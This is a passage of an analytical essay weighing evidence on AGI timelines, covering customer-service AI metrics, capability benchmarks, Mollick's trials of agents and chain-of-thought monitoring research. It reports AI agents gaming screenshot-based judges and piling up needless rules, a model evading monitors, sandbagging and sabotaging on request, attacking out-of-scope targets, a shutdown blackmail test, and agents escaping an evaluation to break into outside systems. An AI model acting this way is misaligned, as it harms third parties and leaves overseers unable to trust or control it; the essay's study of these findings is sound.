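| What the airline counts | Calculation | Resolution rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every contact that the AI closed | 600 / 1,000 | 60% |
| Closed contacts, except where the customer gave up or came back | 480 / 1,000 | 48% |
| Every closed contact, as a share of the 800 that the airline let the AI try | 600 / 800 | 75% |

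All three rates describe the same week. The average can also hide repeat contacts. Suppose 70 of the 120 come back, the airline logs them as new contacts, and the AI closes 42 of them. The airline can then report 642 closed cases out of 1,070. Its rate is still 60%, and the AI's earlier failures make it appear to have done more work.

Salesforce reported in February 2025 that its Agentforce product had handled 380,000 conversations on the company's help site, resolved 84% of them and passed 2% to people. If both percentages are of all conversations, the remaining 14%, or about 53,000, were neither resolved nor passed on. Some of those customers presumably found the answer elsewhere. A low rate of transfers to human staff therefore does not by itself show that an AI works well.

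Even the strictest rate in the table would miss a wrong answer that the customer believed. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for travel after a death in the family. It replied that passengers could apply for the reduced fare after booking, although a page it linked to said they couldn't. Moffatt bought the tickets, and Air Canada refused to give a refund.

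Air Canada argued before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument in February 2024 and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The ruling does not bind other courts, and the chatbot was probably much simpler than today's. But the principle that a company is responsible for what its chatbot tells customers gives employers a reason to supervise AI even when it rarely makes mistakes. Many methods of counting resolved cases would have included Moffatt's original chat.

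### Klarna and Salesforce

Klarna announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two thirds of its customer service chats. It claimed that the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents, matched them on customer satisfaction and reduced repeat inquiries by 25%. Customers finished in under 2 minutes, down from 11.

The figure of 700 is a conversion of the chats into full-time agents. If a full-time agent works 160 hours a month, 700 agents work 6.7 million minutes, or a little under three minutes for each of the 2.3 million chats. Customers used to spend 11 minutes, but both figures can be right because human agents often handle several chats at once. Still, the three-minute average suggests that many of the chats were short and simple, and the third that Klarna left to people may have involved much more than a third of the work.

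In May 2025 Sebastian Siemiatkowski, Klarna's chief executive, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had fallen as a result. Klarna began recruiting people to answer customers remotely and promised that anyone who wanted a human could reach one. It kept the AI assistant, although many commentators took the change to mean that the experiment had failed. In November 2025 Klarna claimed that the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. Most plausibly, AI could handle a large share of the chats, but Klarna had tried to use it for more of them than it could handle well.

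Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, said in a podcast released around the start of September 2025 that AI had let him reduce the company's customer support staff from 9,000 people to about 5,000. Salesforce said it had moved hundreds of the affected employees into other jobs.

The Information reported that by December 2025 Salesforce executives were less confident in language models than a year earlier, and that the company was relying more on fixed rules in Agentforce. One customer, the home-security company Vivint, had found that the AI sometimes failed to send satisfaction surveys despite clear instructions. Vivint and Salesforce solved this with automatic triggers. The fix was sensible, but it made the task reliable through ordinary software rather than the AI. The episode does not show that Salesforce needed to bring back the 4,000 people.

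Few companies have gone as far. When Gartner surveyed 321 customer service leaders in October 2025, only 20% had reduced staff because of AI. Gartner later predicted that half of the companies that had made such cuts would rehire by 2027, often under different job titles. This forecast covers only a minority of companies and doesn't measure how many have already rehired.

In November 2026 Anthropic published interviews with 58 of its customers in many industries. Only two reported that employees had lost their jobs to automation, according to HeadTopics' *AI導入事例の多くはコスト削減ではなく生産性の向上と加速によって価値を生み出しており*. About two thirds had hired less because of AI, ten had hired more, and nine had cut back on outsourcing. Companies such as Klarna hire many of their customer service agents through contractors, so when AI replaces those agents, the company can truthfully report that it laid off nobody.

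### Range, reliability and supervision

The software records cover a wider range of work than the benchmarks do, including live emergencies and vague requests. They give weaker evidence that AI can decide what to do next. Anthropic selected 129 moments when its researchers had taken an unhelpful direction, and it asked Claude for a better next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the human choice 64% of the time. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. Such a model is useful for a second opinion but would be a poor replacement for someone who usually chooses well.

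AI's range is easier to overestimate in customer service. Klarna's AI handled two thirds of its chats, while Alibaba considered fewer than 10% suitable for AI in the same year. But a payments company gets many questions about refunds and due dates, and neither Klarna nor Salesforce has published how well its AI handles fraud, grief or problems that no policy covers.

Reliability is also harder to judge in customer service than in software. Bun's users could report the 19 regressions, and the team could fix each one for everybody. A customer who believes a wrong answer may never report it, and correcting it helps only that customer. The closest equivalent to a defect count would be a regular audit in which people reread a random sample of closed cases and contact some of the customers. Companies that publish a resolution rate rarely publish the results of such an audit.

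Both kinds of record leave out how much human time supervision takes. Sumner lists many of his interventions, which is unusual, but he doesn't give the hours they took. Klarna estimates that its AI did the work of 853 agents, but gives no matching figure for the staff who check its answers, update its instructions and deal with customers it has annoyed. If an AI does the work of 100 agents but needs 40 people to support it, the company has saved the work of 60. Anthropic has at least measured how supervision has grown, and its agents' long waits suggest that human attention is limiting what they can do.

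## Tests across many domains and on unfamiliar tasks

Most of the evidence so far comes from software and customer service, where companies have tried hardest to use AI. Claim B also depends on how well AI performs in other domains. If AI becomes good only at the tasks companies train it on, its coding should keep improving while most of its other abilities stay poor. If it improves at nearly everything but at different speeds, its weak areas only lag behind the others, and general intelligence could arrive soon after AI masters its best domains.

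### One scale for many benchmarks

A single benchmark can't track progress for long, because early models score close to zero and later ones score close to 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI publishes, avoids this problem by putting 41 benchmarks on one scale. Suppose one model has taken tests A and B, and another has taken B and C. Their scores on B show how the two models compare, so Epoch AI can estimate how much harder C is than A.

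The method gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, *s*. A model's expected score follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(C − D)))

On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 140 should score 27%, one at 150 should score 50%, and one at 160 should score 73%. For capabilities far above or below 150, the curve is almost flat, so the benchmark is little help in telling which model is better.

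Epoch runs some of the benchmarks itself under consistent conditions, but it takes other scores from outside sources that mostly use different harnesses, according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index. A small gap between two models on the ECI may therefore come from a difference in harnesses.

The best score has risen from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, according to Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra*. These numbers have no meaning outside the scale. The increase shows that models have become much better at benchmarks in general, but not how close they are to human performance.

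### What one factor explains

AI models that are unusually good at coding are usually good at science questions too. If their skills were confined to separate domains, they would often be mediocre at science. Epoch AI ranked models on 17 benchmarks and measured how closely the rankings agreed, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. The median was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) compared eight benchmarks and found a positive correlation in all 28 pairs.

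Psychologists found the same pattern in people long ago and called the common factor *g*, for general intelligence. As Krakauer points out, "general" in this sense refers to correlations between abilities, not to how many abilities somebody has. That difference matters a great deal for claim B. Imagine three models with these scores:

| Model | Writing code | Planning a funeral |
|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 50% | 5% |
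| Middle | 70% | 10% |
| Newest | 90% | 15% |

The correlation is perfect, so one factor explains all the variation between the models. Yet the newest model is still excellent at code and very bad at tasks involving funerals. A single dominant factor is evidence that abilities improve together, but it does not show that they reach the same level.

Part of the correlation also comes from time. A child's height and vocabulary both increase with age, though neither causes the other. Newer models have had more training and computing power, and their makers work on many benchmarks at once, so scores in two domains could rise together even if no skill carried over between them.

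Researchers also disagree about whether there is only one factor. The *ADELE technical blog* mentions three analyses, which found three factors, one factor and two factors. It attributes the disagreement to the changing set of models and to benchmarks that cover too little of what minds can do. Epoch AI did the analysis that found two. Its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that one dimension predicts most scores very well, and names the main pattern in what remains after Anthropic's Claude. A company's training choices seem to give its models a distinctive pattern of scores, but the effect is fairly small.

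Experimental History's *Infinite midwit* makes the more basic objection that tests can only measure problems with clear boundaries and checkable answers, so repeatedly finding the same factor shows only that the tests keep covering the same kind of problem. The question "How do I live a good life?", for example, is not on any of the 41 benchmarks. This is a fair criticism of the ECI as a measure of general intelligence, though it would apply equally to human IQ tests, which still predict quite a lot.

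A single number is least useful for comparing models with people. Mollick's *The Shape of the Thing* reported that in March 2026 the best models scored 94% on a set of graduate-level science questions. Graduate students with access to Google scored about 70% in their own field and 34% outside it. In the same month, the best model scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that people can solve. No single ECI score could place a person below the models on the first test and far above them on the second. Epoch AI itself calls the assumption of a single capability over-simplified.

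### How far other work lags behind software

METR applied its time-horizon method to other domains in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). It found that horizons in science questions, competition mathematics and programming were roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more and were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at similar rates. Tesla's self-driving software was improving much more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year.

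A gap of 40 to 100 times takes 5.3 to 6.6 doublings to cover. At one doubling every four months, screen work would be about two years behind programming. Self-driving, which is improving more slowly, would need nine to eleven years to improve by the same factor. Both domains lag behind software, but only self-driving gives much support to a decade-long wait. The comparison dates from July 2025, and the lags may have changed since.

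OpenAI's GDPval tests AI on 1,320 office tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks, and other professionals compare the AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. At the launch in September 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert on just under half of the tasks. By March 2026, the latest models did so on 82% of them, according to Mollick.

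Such a fast rise across a wide range of occupations is hard to reconcile with competence in only a few domains. But the tasks are well defined and self-contained. The AI gets the files and clear instructions, submits one piece of work and never has to ask a colleague anything.

The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety released a month after GDPval, uses 240 whole projects from freelancers, in fields including architecture, animation and game design. Evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the result. The best agent at launch succeeded on six projects, or 2.5%. Today's agents may do far better, but the two launches were so close together that progress can't explain much of the difference between almost half on GDPval and 2.5% here. Whole projects are longer, acceptance by a client is a stricter standard than a comparison that allows ties, and many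 of these projects required the agent to look carefully at what it had made.

### Ten abilities of an educated adult

Occupational tests mix many abilities, so they don't show which one is missing when an AI fails. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these abilities in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of human test results. The paper's 33 co-authors include Gary Marcus and Eric Schmidt, who have disagreed sharply about what AI would achieve in mathematics.

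Each of the ten abilities is worth 10 points:

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Define a positive externality | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find a warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip with awkward constraints | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Answer questions about a whole film | 2 | 4 |
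| Long-term memory storage | Recall the layout a user showed it last week | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recall facts without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Say which flat shape folds into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech and repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Compare numbers or react to a signal quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

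GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 in seven of the ten abilities, including several that have little to do with writing code. The profile therefore looks much more like broad progress at different rates than mastery of one or two fields. The three abilities that did not improve were speed and both kinds of long-term memory.

Adaptation counts for only 1 of the total's 100 points, although claim C is about adaptable intelligence. In the adaptation test, a system sorts cards by an unstated rule, which it has to work out from being told whether it was right. Both models scored zero. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes the related criticism that breadth in this definition means covering different domains and does not require a system to cope with new conditions.

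Hendrycks and colleagues list scores on their project page only for these two models, and both are now old. Todd guessed early in 2026 that GPT-5.4 with a good harness would do better, especially on memory, but would not reach 100%. He also doubted that 100% would be enough for AGI, since some abilities are hard to test. He listed things that AI still did worse than almost everyone, including organizing a contractor to decorate a bathroom, piloting a drone, and running a vending machine while somebody tried to scam it.

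One of the definition's co-authors thinks most of the gaps will close through ordinary engineering. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, examined the gaps one at a time. On a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in May 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in August 2025, against a human average of 88.9%. Models also scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual IQ test when given the puzzles as text, which suggests they had more trouble seeing the puzzles than reasoning about them. On videos of physically possible and impossible events, however, the best models scored barely above chance.

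Khoja and Hiscott expect that only continual learning, the ability to keep gaining skills and knowledge after training, will need a breakthrough. Khoja gives even odds that a public model will score above 95% by the end of 2028. Such a model could still have a serious weakness, because full marks in nine abilities and little more than half marks in long-term memory would be enough to pass 95%.

### Why the average can mislead

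The total treats abilities as interchangeable, so a high score in one makes up for a low score in another. A geometric mean instead multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero.

| Profile | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| All ten abilities at 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Nine at 90%, one at 30% | 84% | 81% |
| Nine at 90%, one at 1% | 81% | 57% |
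| Nine at 90%, one at 0% | 81% | 0% |

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% overall and still have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) proposes a stricter total score. It averages a range of means, from the arithmetic to the harmonic. Weak abilities lower the harmonic mean even more than the geometric mean. GPT-4's score falls from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5's falls to 24%.

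These results depend on an arbitrary floor, the tiny positive number that Fourati substitutes for each zero so that the formulas still work. This floor gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. A true zero would give 0%, and a floor of 1% would give about 39%. Nobody can measure memory precisely enough to say which floor is right. The more robust finding is that raising GPT-5's long-term memory storage from 0% to 30% would lift its geometric mean to about 54% whichever floor is used, while adding only 3 points to its ordinary average.

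The appropriate kind of average depends on the work. An AI that can't hear would be useless for answering the airline's phones, but that would hardly matter to the hotel software team. Claims A and B can both be true because a domain can suit AI if it rarely needs the abilities that AI lacks, or if people have found workarounds, which Hendrycks and colleagues call "capability contortions". For example, a model with no lasting memory can reread an entire code base each time it starts work. It will seem to know the project, but the method takes a lot of computation and fails when a task builds up weeks of history.

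### Learning an unfamiliar game

A system could score well on all ten abilities because its makers trained it on similar questions. François Chollet designed a different kind of test to avoid this. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he treats intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, taking into account what the system already knew, how much practice it had and how hard the new tasks were. If two people become equally skilled at a card game, but one learns to win after five hands and the other needs 500, the first is more intelligent in Chollet's sense. A company can make a system skilled at a known game by training it enough, so that skill is weak evidence of how the system would handle a new game.

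Chollet's first test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule. The player sees a few examples and must apply the rule to a new grid. AI has more or less solved it. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% in July 2026, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests. AI took longer to do well on a harder version, ARC-AGI-2. GPT-5 Pro scored about 18% on it in 2025, as Fourati notes.

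ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small interactive games that have no instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to get there. The score depends on how many actions the AI takes compared with people, so an AI that eventually wins by trying everything gets little credit. People can solve all the games. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3*, *Claude Opus 5* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (all 2026) give these results:

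| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, provider's harness | 99.9% |

The last two rows describe the same model on the same day. The ARC Prize Foundation compares models using the standard harness, which works the same way for every company's models. The other harness lets a model use its maker's features for managing context, which is the text available to the model while it works.

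OpenAI concluded that Astra had saturated the benchmark. Greg Brockman suggested that people would look back on this period as the time when AGI was created, and added, "I think it might be about this model" (Live Science, *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*). The ARC Prize Foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. Independent researchers and benchmark creators also warned that Astra's record scores depend heavily on prompt optimization, according to Live Science.

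The 99.9% score is relevant to what the product can do, because customers buy the model together with the software around it. The 62.7% score is better for judging progress since March, and even that is a very large improvement for six months. The difference between the two scores suggests that much of Astra's remaining trouble came from keeping track of what it had already discovered, since context management helps with that.

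This is the best evidence against the view that AI can handle only familiar problems, though six months earlier results on the same test had strongly supported that view. But the games are small, closed worlds where every action gets an immediate and accurate response. When a supplier withdraws a component, the hotel team may wait a week to find out whether its replacement works, and the supplier's salesman may mislead them. An ARC-AGI-3 score also measures only learning within one game, not whether the system still remembers the lesson the next day.

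### Memory that outlasts the task

AI companies freeze a model's internal settings, or weights, when training ends. Whatever the model learns on the job exists only in its context. Hassabis and Forrester both pointed to this gap. Todd put the limit at about a week's worth of context early in 2026.

Companies have two main ways to extend this. They can let the model keep notes, which it or another copy reads before starting work, or they can change the model's weights. Khoja and Hiscott recount that in 2025 Dario Amodei suggested a company might update a model's weights during a long task or train it to be better at learning from its context. He thought several existing ideas were close to what was needed.

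Most of the visible progress in 2026 has been in the first method. The jump from 62.7% to 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 shows how much an AI can improve within a task by managing context better. Notes also work well for facts. If a supervisor tells the airline's AI on Monday that a certain voucher has expired, the AI needs only one line in a file to get it right on Friday.

Notes are much worse at capturing skills. An experienced agent at the same desk can often hear that a caller is lying but could not write down how she does it. Notes also take up space, and somebody has to decide which ones to throw away. A trial in November 2026 showed what can happen when nobody makes that decision.

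### Mollick's trials of Claude Fable 5.2

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, had early access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and published his results in the newsletter One Useful Thing on 9 November. His standard for AGI was an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do on a computer. This excludes physical work, dealing with other people and, as he admits, most jobs. He concluded that Fable "almost" met this standard and called it "Jagged AGI".

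Mollick deliberately chose tasks from different fields:

- **Hardware:** he asked Fable to turn a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console. He could find no public instructions for this. Fable read the code of the keyboard's two control programs and wrote six working games on the first try.
- **Business:** he asked for a company that would make $20,000 a year and take him 20 minutes a month. Fable screened 22 ideas and proposed a newsletter that would warn equipment sellers about upcoming parks and water projects. It read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of MBA students had submitted the plan.
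- **Literature:** Fable rebuilt a notoriously hard course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, with material on each of the 35 major works. Mollick and other AI models found no major errors.
- **Research:** Fable chose a question about the cost of registering a company, found the data and wrote the paper. It estimated that registrations rose by about 17% when Colorado cut its fee from $50 to $1. On a first read, Mollick thought the paper was better than he would expect from a second-year PhD student.

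The failures were similar. Fable's first version of the Auden course was accurate but, in Mollick's words, "a brutal slog through the most boring webpages". The second version was a children's game about ringing bells. Fable had not noticed these faults itself, though it could fix them in minutes once Mollick pointed them out. The research paper reached 182 pages because Fable answered every criticism with another analysis and never cut anything.

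The same thing happened on a larger scale when Mollick had teams of agents build imaginary 3D worlds. 新智元's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), a Chinese summary of his post, describes how it went:

1. The agents built 328 worlds in two days. The quality varied, and three teams had independently made a whirlwind of animals. One used reindeer, one used manta rays and one used storks.
2. Mollick told the agents to stop building and polish what they had.
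3. They decided that a polished world had to beat the old version in 12 screenshots, with other agents as judges. Teams soon learned to improve only what appeared in the screenshots.
4. The lead agent banned this and wrote a rulebook. Each new problem led to a new rule, and no rule was ever removed.
5. Twelve days later the rulebook had 204 sections and 87,500 words. Simply reading it used up a large part of an agent's context, and approving one world took about a day.

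The number of new worlds fell from hundreds a day to about ten. Mollick then had Fable set up a separate team of agents as consultants, and their changes brought it back above 30 a day. So the agents could repair the system once he told them it needed repair. The rulebook was in effect their long-term memory, and as with all such notes, the agents were much better at adding to it than at judging what still mattered.

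Mollick points out that people build bureaucracies too, and that his instruction to "polish" was vague. But a good manager would probably have asked what he meant, or noticed by the second day that almost nothing was getting finished.

These trials are informative but not a controlled test. Mollick picked the tasks and judged most of the results, no human experts did the same work, and nobody has fully checked the research paper. He stopped the business before it had to find a customer. Downes (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, found the demonstration convincing but could not afford to test the model himself. The fields are also less varied than they look. Fable delivered games, websites, data analysis and text, so it was often using its programming skill to do work in other subjects.

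Mollick believes that simple errors are no longer the main problem. That may be true of Fable, but such errors were still easy to find earlier in the year. Stanford's 2026 *AI Index* reported that the best model read an analogue clock correctly only about half the time.

### Are the limits still domains?

"Limited domains" fits the evidence of 2026 poorly, though it was reasonable in 2023, when AI could do little besides write and answer questions. Models that are better at code are usually better at science questions too, experts in dozens of occupations often can't fault AI's work, and Fable produced respectable work in entrepreneurship and literary history without any special preparation by Mollick.

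AI now has similar strengths and weaknesses across domains. It is good at self-contained tasks with clear instructions in almost any subject it can handle as text or code. It is weaker at work that lasts for weeks, depends on close attention to images, or requires noticing that the result is dull, too long or irrelevant. The software team and the service desk both do some of each kind of work. Physical skills are the main exception, and still fit the old idea of separate domains well.

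This suggests that the first half of claim B, about unevenness, is right, but it weakens the reasons for expecting a long wait. If AI lacks a few general abilities, such as lasting memory and a sense of when to stop, rather than knowledge of many separate fields, companies would not have to train it in each field. One breakthrough could improve its work in all of them at once.

The part of a software engineer's job that is hardest to automate requires the same memory and judgement as the hardest part of most other jobs. AI could do most of a software team's work without that memory and judgement, because programmers can organize projects around tests and written records. But to do nearly all of the work, AI might need abilities that would make it far more general than the forecast expects at that stage.

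## Evidence on explainability and ethical conduct

Claim C is that an adaptable, explainable and ethical AI is still a long way off. Tests on unfamiliar games and lasting memory provide evidence about adaptability, but most definitions of AGI don't mention explainability or ethics. For example, the ten-ability test by Hendrycks and colleagues gives no points for explaining a decision truthfully or for not accessing other people's computers without permission.

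### Three meanings of "explainable"

Suppose the imaginary airline's AI refuses a refund to a passenger who missed her flight because of a funeral. "Explainable" could mean any of these:

- The AI gives a reason. It tells the passenger that her fare doesn't allow refunds.
- The reason is accurate. The fare rule really did cause the refusal, and the passenger's angry tone did not.
- Researchers can trace the cause. They can find the activity inside the network that represents the fare rule, and show that changing it changes the decision.

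Current chatbots easily meet the lowest of these standards, because they produce a fluent reason for almost anything, including a wrong answer. Accuracy and traceability are harder to achieve, and an AI could have one without the other. For example, a person can correctly explain why she chose a restaurant even though no neuroscientist could confirm it from a brain scan.

### Whether written reasoning is accurate

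Before they answer, most leading models write out their working, which researchers call the chain of thought. Developers often have a second AI, called a monitor, search this text for signs of misconduct. Monitoring works only if the text reflects what drives the model's behaviour.

In one common test, researchers ask a model the same question with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favours answer B. If the hint makes the model switch to B, an accurate explanation should mention the hint. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

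OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports similar tests on newer models. A monitor reads the model's chain of thought and answers a question about what the model did. Some tests plant a hint, while in others the monitor has to identify which steps the model took or whether it cheated on a coding task. The score, g-mean², is the share of true cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores 0.

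Astra scored lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths of reasoning, mainly because it wrote less, and sometimes almost nothing. When it wrote as much as Sol, most of the gap closed. On some health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave a seemingly unrelated reason. Astra's final answers to those questions acknowledged the influence more often than Sol's did. An AI's explanation to a customer can therefore be more accurate than its chain of thought.

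### Astra became harder to monitor

OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026), released with Astra in September, that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. It also considered Astra better aligned, meaning that it more often behaved as people intended. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without the monitor noticing, and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. Because the testers asked for this behaviour, it is not evidence that Astra tends to do these things unprompted.

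Astra also has much more control over what it writes in its chain of thought. OpenAI gave models instructions such as alternating capital and small letters, or pretending to work on a different question. It compared chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, which are words or pieces of words:

| Model | Chains that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

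A model that can control what it writes in its reasoning could write misleading reasoning. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning it needs inside innocent-looking text, so any hidden misconduct may be limited to tasks it can do without written reasoning. But there are now many more of those tasks. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) suggest that the time horizon for work without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold.

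Astra uses a design called a looped Transformer, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly before producing a word. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were less worried about Astra than about other companies copying and extending the design until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo urged OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for monitoring. Pachocki co-wrote a 2025 paper that described chain-of-thought monitoring as valuable but "fragile", as Gizmodo noted. OpenAI is fairly confident that the design did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning, but is still looking for the cause.

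The trend continued in November with GPT-6.2 Astra, which is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, according to the OpenAI documentation quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Monitors that see both its reasoning and its actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

This is some of the best evidence for claim C, because written reasoning became less informative as the models became more capable. But it is weak evidence for a wait of ten years, because much of Astra's decline came from writing less, and OpenAI is studying training methods that might reverse the decline.

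### Finding causes inside the network

Researchers have made more progress on tracing causes. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a method for finding concepts that influence Claude's answers but may never appear in its text. A model processes text in layers, and each layer updates a long list of numbers, the model's activity at that point. The method, called the Jacobian lens, works as follows:

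1. For each layer, the researchers calculate how a small change in the activity, *h*, would affect the activity in the final layer, both at the current word and at later ones.
2. They average this effect over 1,000 prompts, which gives a matrix for the layer: J = average of ∂*h*(final) / ∂*h*(layer).
3. They multiply the layer's activity by J and convert the result into a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to write.
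4. They swap one concept for another inside the network and check whether the answer changes.

For example, they asked Claude to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared on the internal list, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped "spider" for "ant", Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this type, swaps produced the expected new answer in 70% of trials with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% with Haiku 4.5. The swap shows that the concept helped cause the answer, which the word's presence on the list could not show by itself.

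The lens can also reveal a conflict that the model's explanation leaves out. Gurnee and colleagues identified which of two options Sonnet 4.5 preferred, then made its reply begin by choosing the other. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in the model's internal activity, but in 88% of cases the model still argued for the option it had not preferred.

The method has serious limits. It names only concepts that fit in a single token, and some of its lists make no sense to the researchers. It also doesn't show how concepts relate to one another. If "funeral" and "refuse" both appeared on the airline AI's list, the list wouldn't show whether the funeral had counted for or against the refund.

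Much of the model's processing also bypasses the concepts the lens can find. In one experiment, researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" inside the network while Claude read a Spanish passage. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, Claude named Victor Hugo, but it still continued the passage in Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues warn that well-practised harmful behaviour might be just as automatic, so a harmless-looking list of concepts from the lens can't prove that a model is safe.

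Outsiders can try the method on models whose internal settings are public, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on one of them. Researchers can now trace some of the causes of some answers, but they are still far from doing this for every decision an airline's AI makes.

### Knowing the rules and following them

An AI can know ethical norms without acting on them. Tests of moral judgement mostly measure knowledge, and models do well on them. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Dillion and colleagues found that Americans rated GPT-4o's moral advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than advice from The Ethicist, a New York Times column. These ratings don't prove that the advice was right or that GPT-4o would act ethically itself.

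AISI's tests of Astra show how far knowledge and conduct can differ. AISI gave Astra difficult cybersecurity tasks in a simulation where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. In a subset of runs chosen as likely to cause trouble, Astra always considered the limits of the task in its reasoning, but it often went on to attack targets outside them. Astra attacked such targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

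Clear instructions therefore helped a lot, but most employees know without written instructions that they shouldn't attack strangers' computers. Astra also often considered that the environment might be simulated, and AISI does not yet know how much this affected its behaviour.

Astra did much better than Sol in OpenAI's workplace tests, which used deliberately tricky tasks in email, sales and other software. OpenAI ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy for when the agent should ask the user for approval.

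| Unwanted outcome | Sol, no policy | Astra, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Leak of private data | 14.1% | 4.3% | 8.8% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorized message to an outsider | 12.9% | 1.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% |

The rate for transactions can exceed the overall rate, presumably because only some tasks involve a transaction. The policy reduced Astra's unauthorized transactions but not its data leaks.

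A model may also behave better because it recognizes a test. Apollo Research tested Astra for deception and found that the model's reasoning contained references to being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning the testers requested. Apollo therefore concluded that the low rates of misconduct it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

Gurnee and colleagues measured how much recognizing a test affected the behaviour of an older model, Sonnet 4.5. In a fictional scenario, the model could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. After the researchers suppressed the internal concepts linked to recognizing a test, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%). The model still usually refused on ethical grounds, so recognizing the test explains some, but not most, of its good behaviour.

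### Real intrusions and a cancelled release

In July 2026, while trying to complete their assignment, OpenAI's agents got out of a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* lists other intrusions by OpenAI's agents into Australia's Medicare system, a service for Ruby programmers and a German coding forum. The agents also targeted US government websites, and in more than 50 cases they posted images from ChatGPT users on photo-sharing sites.

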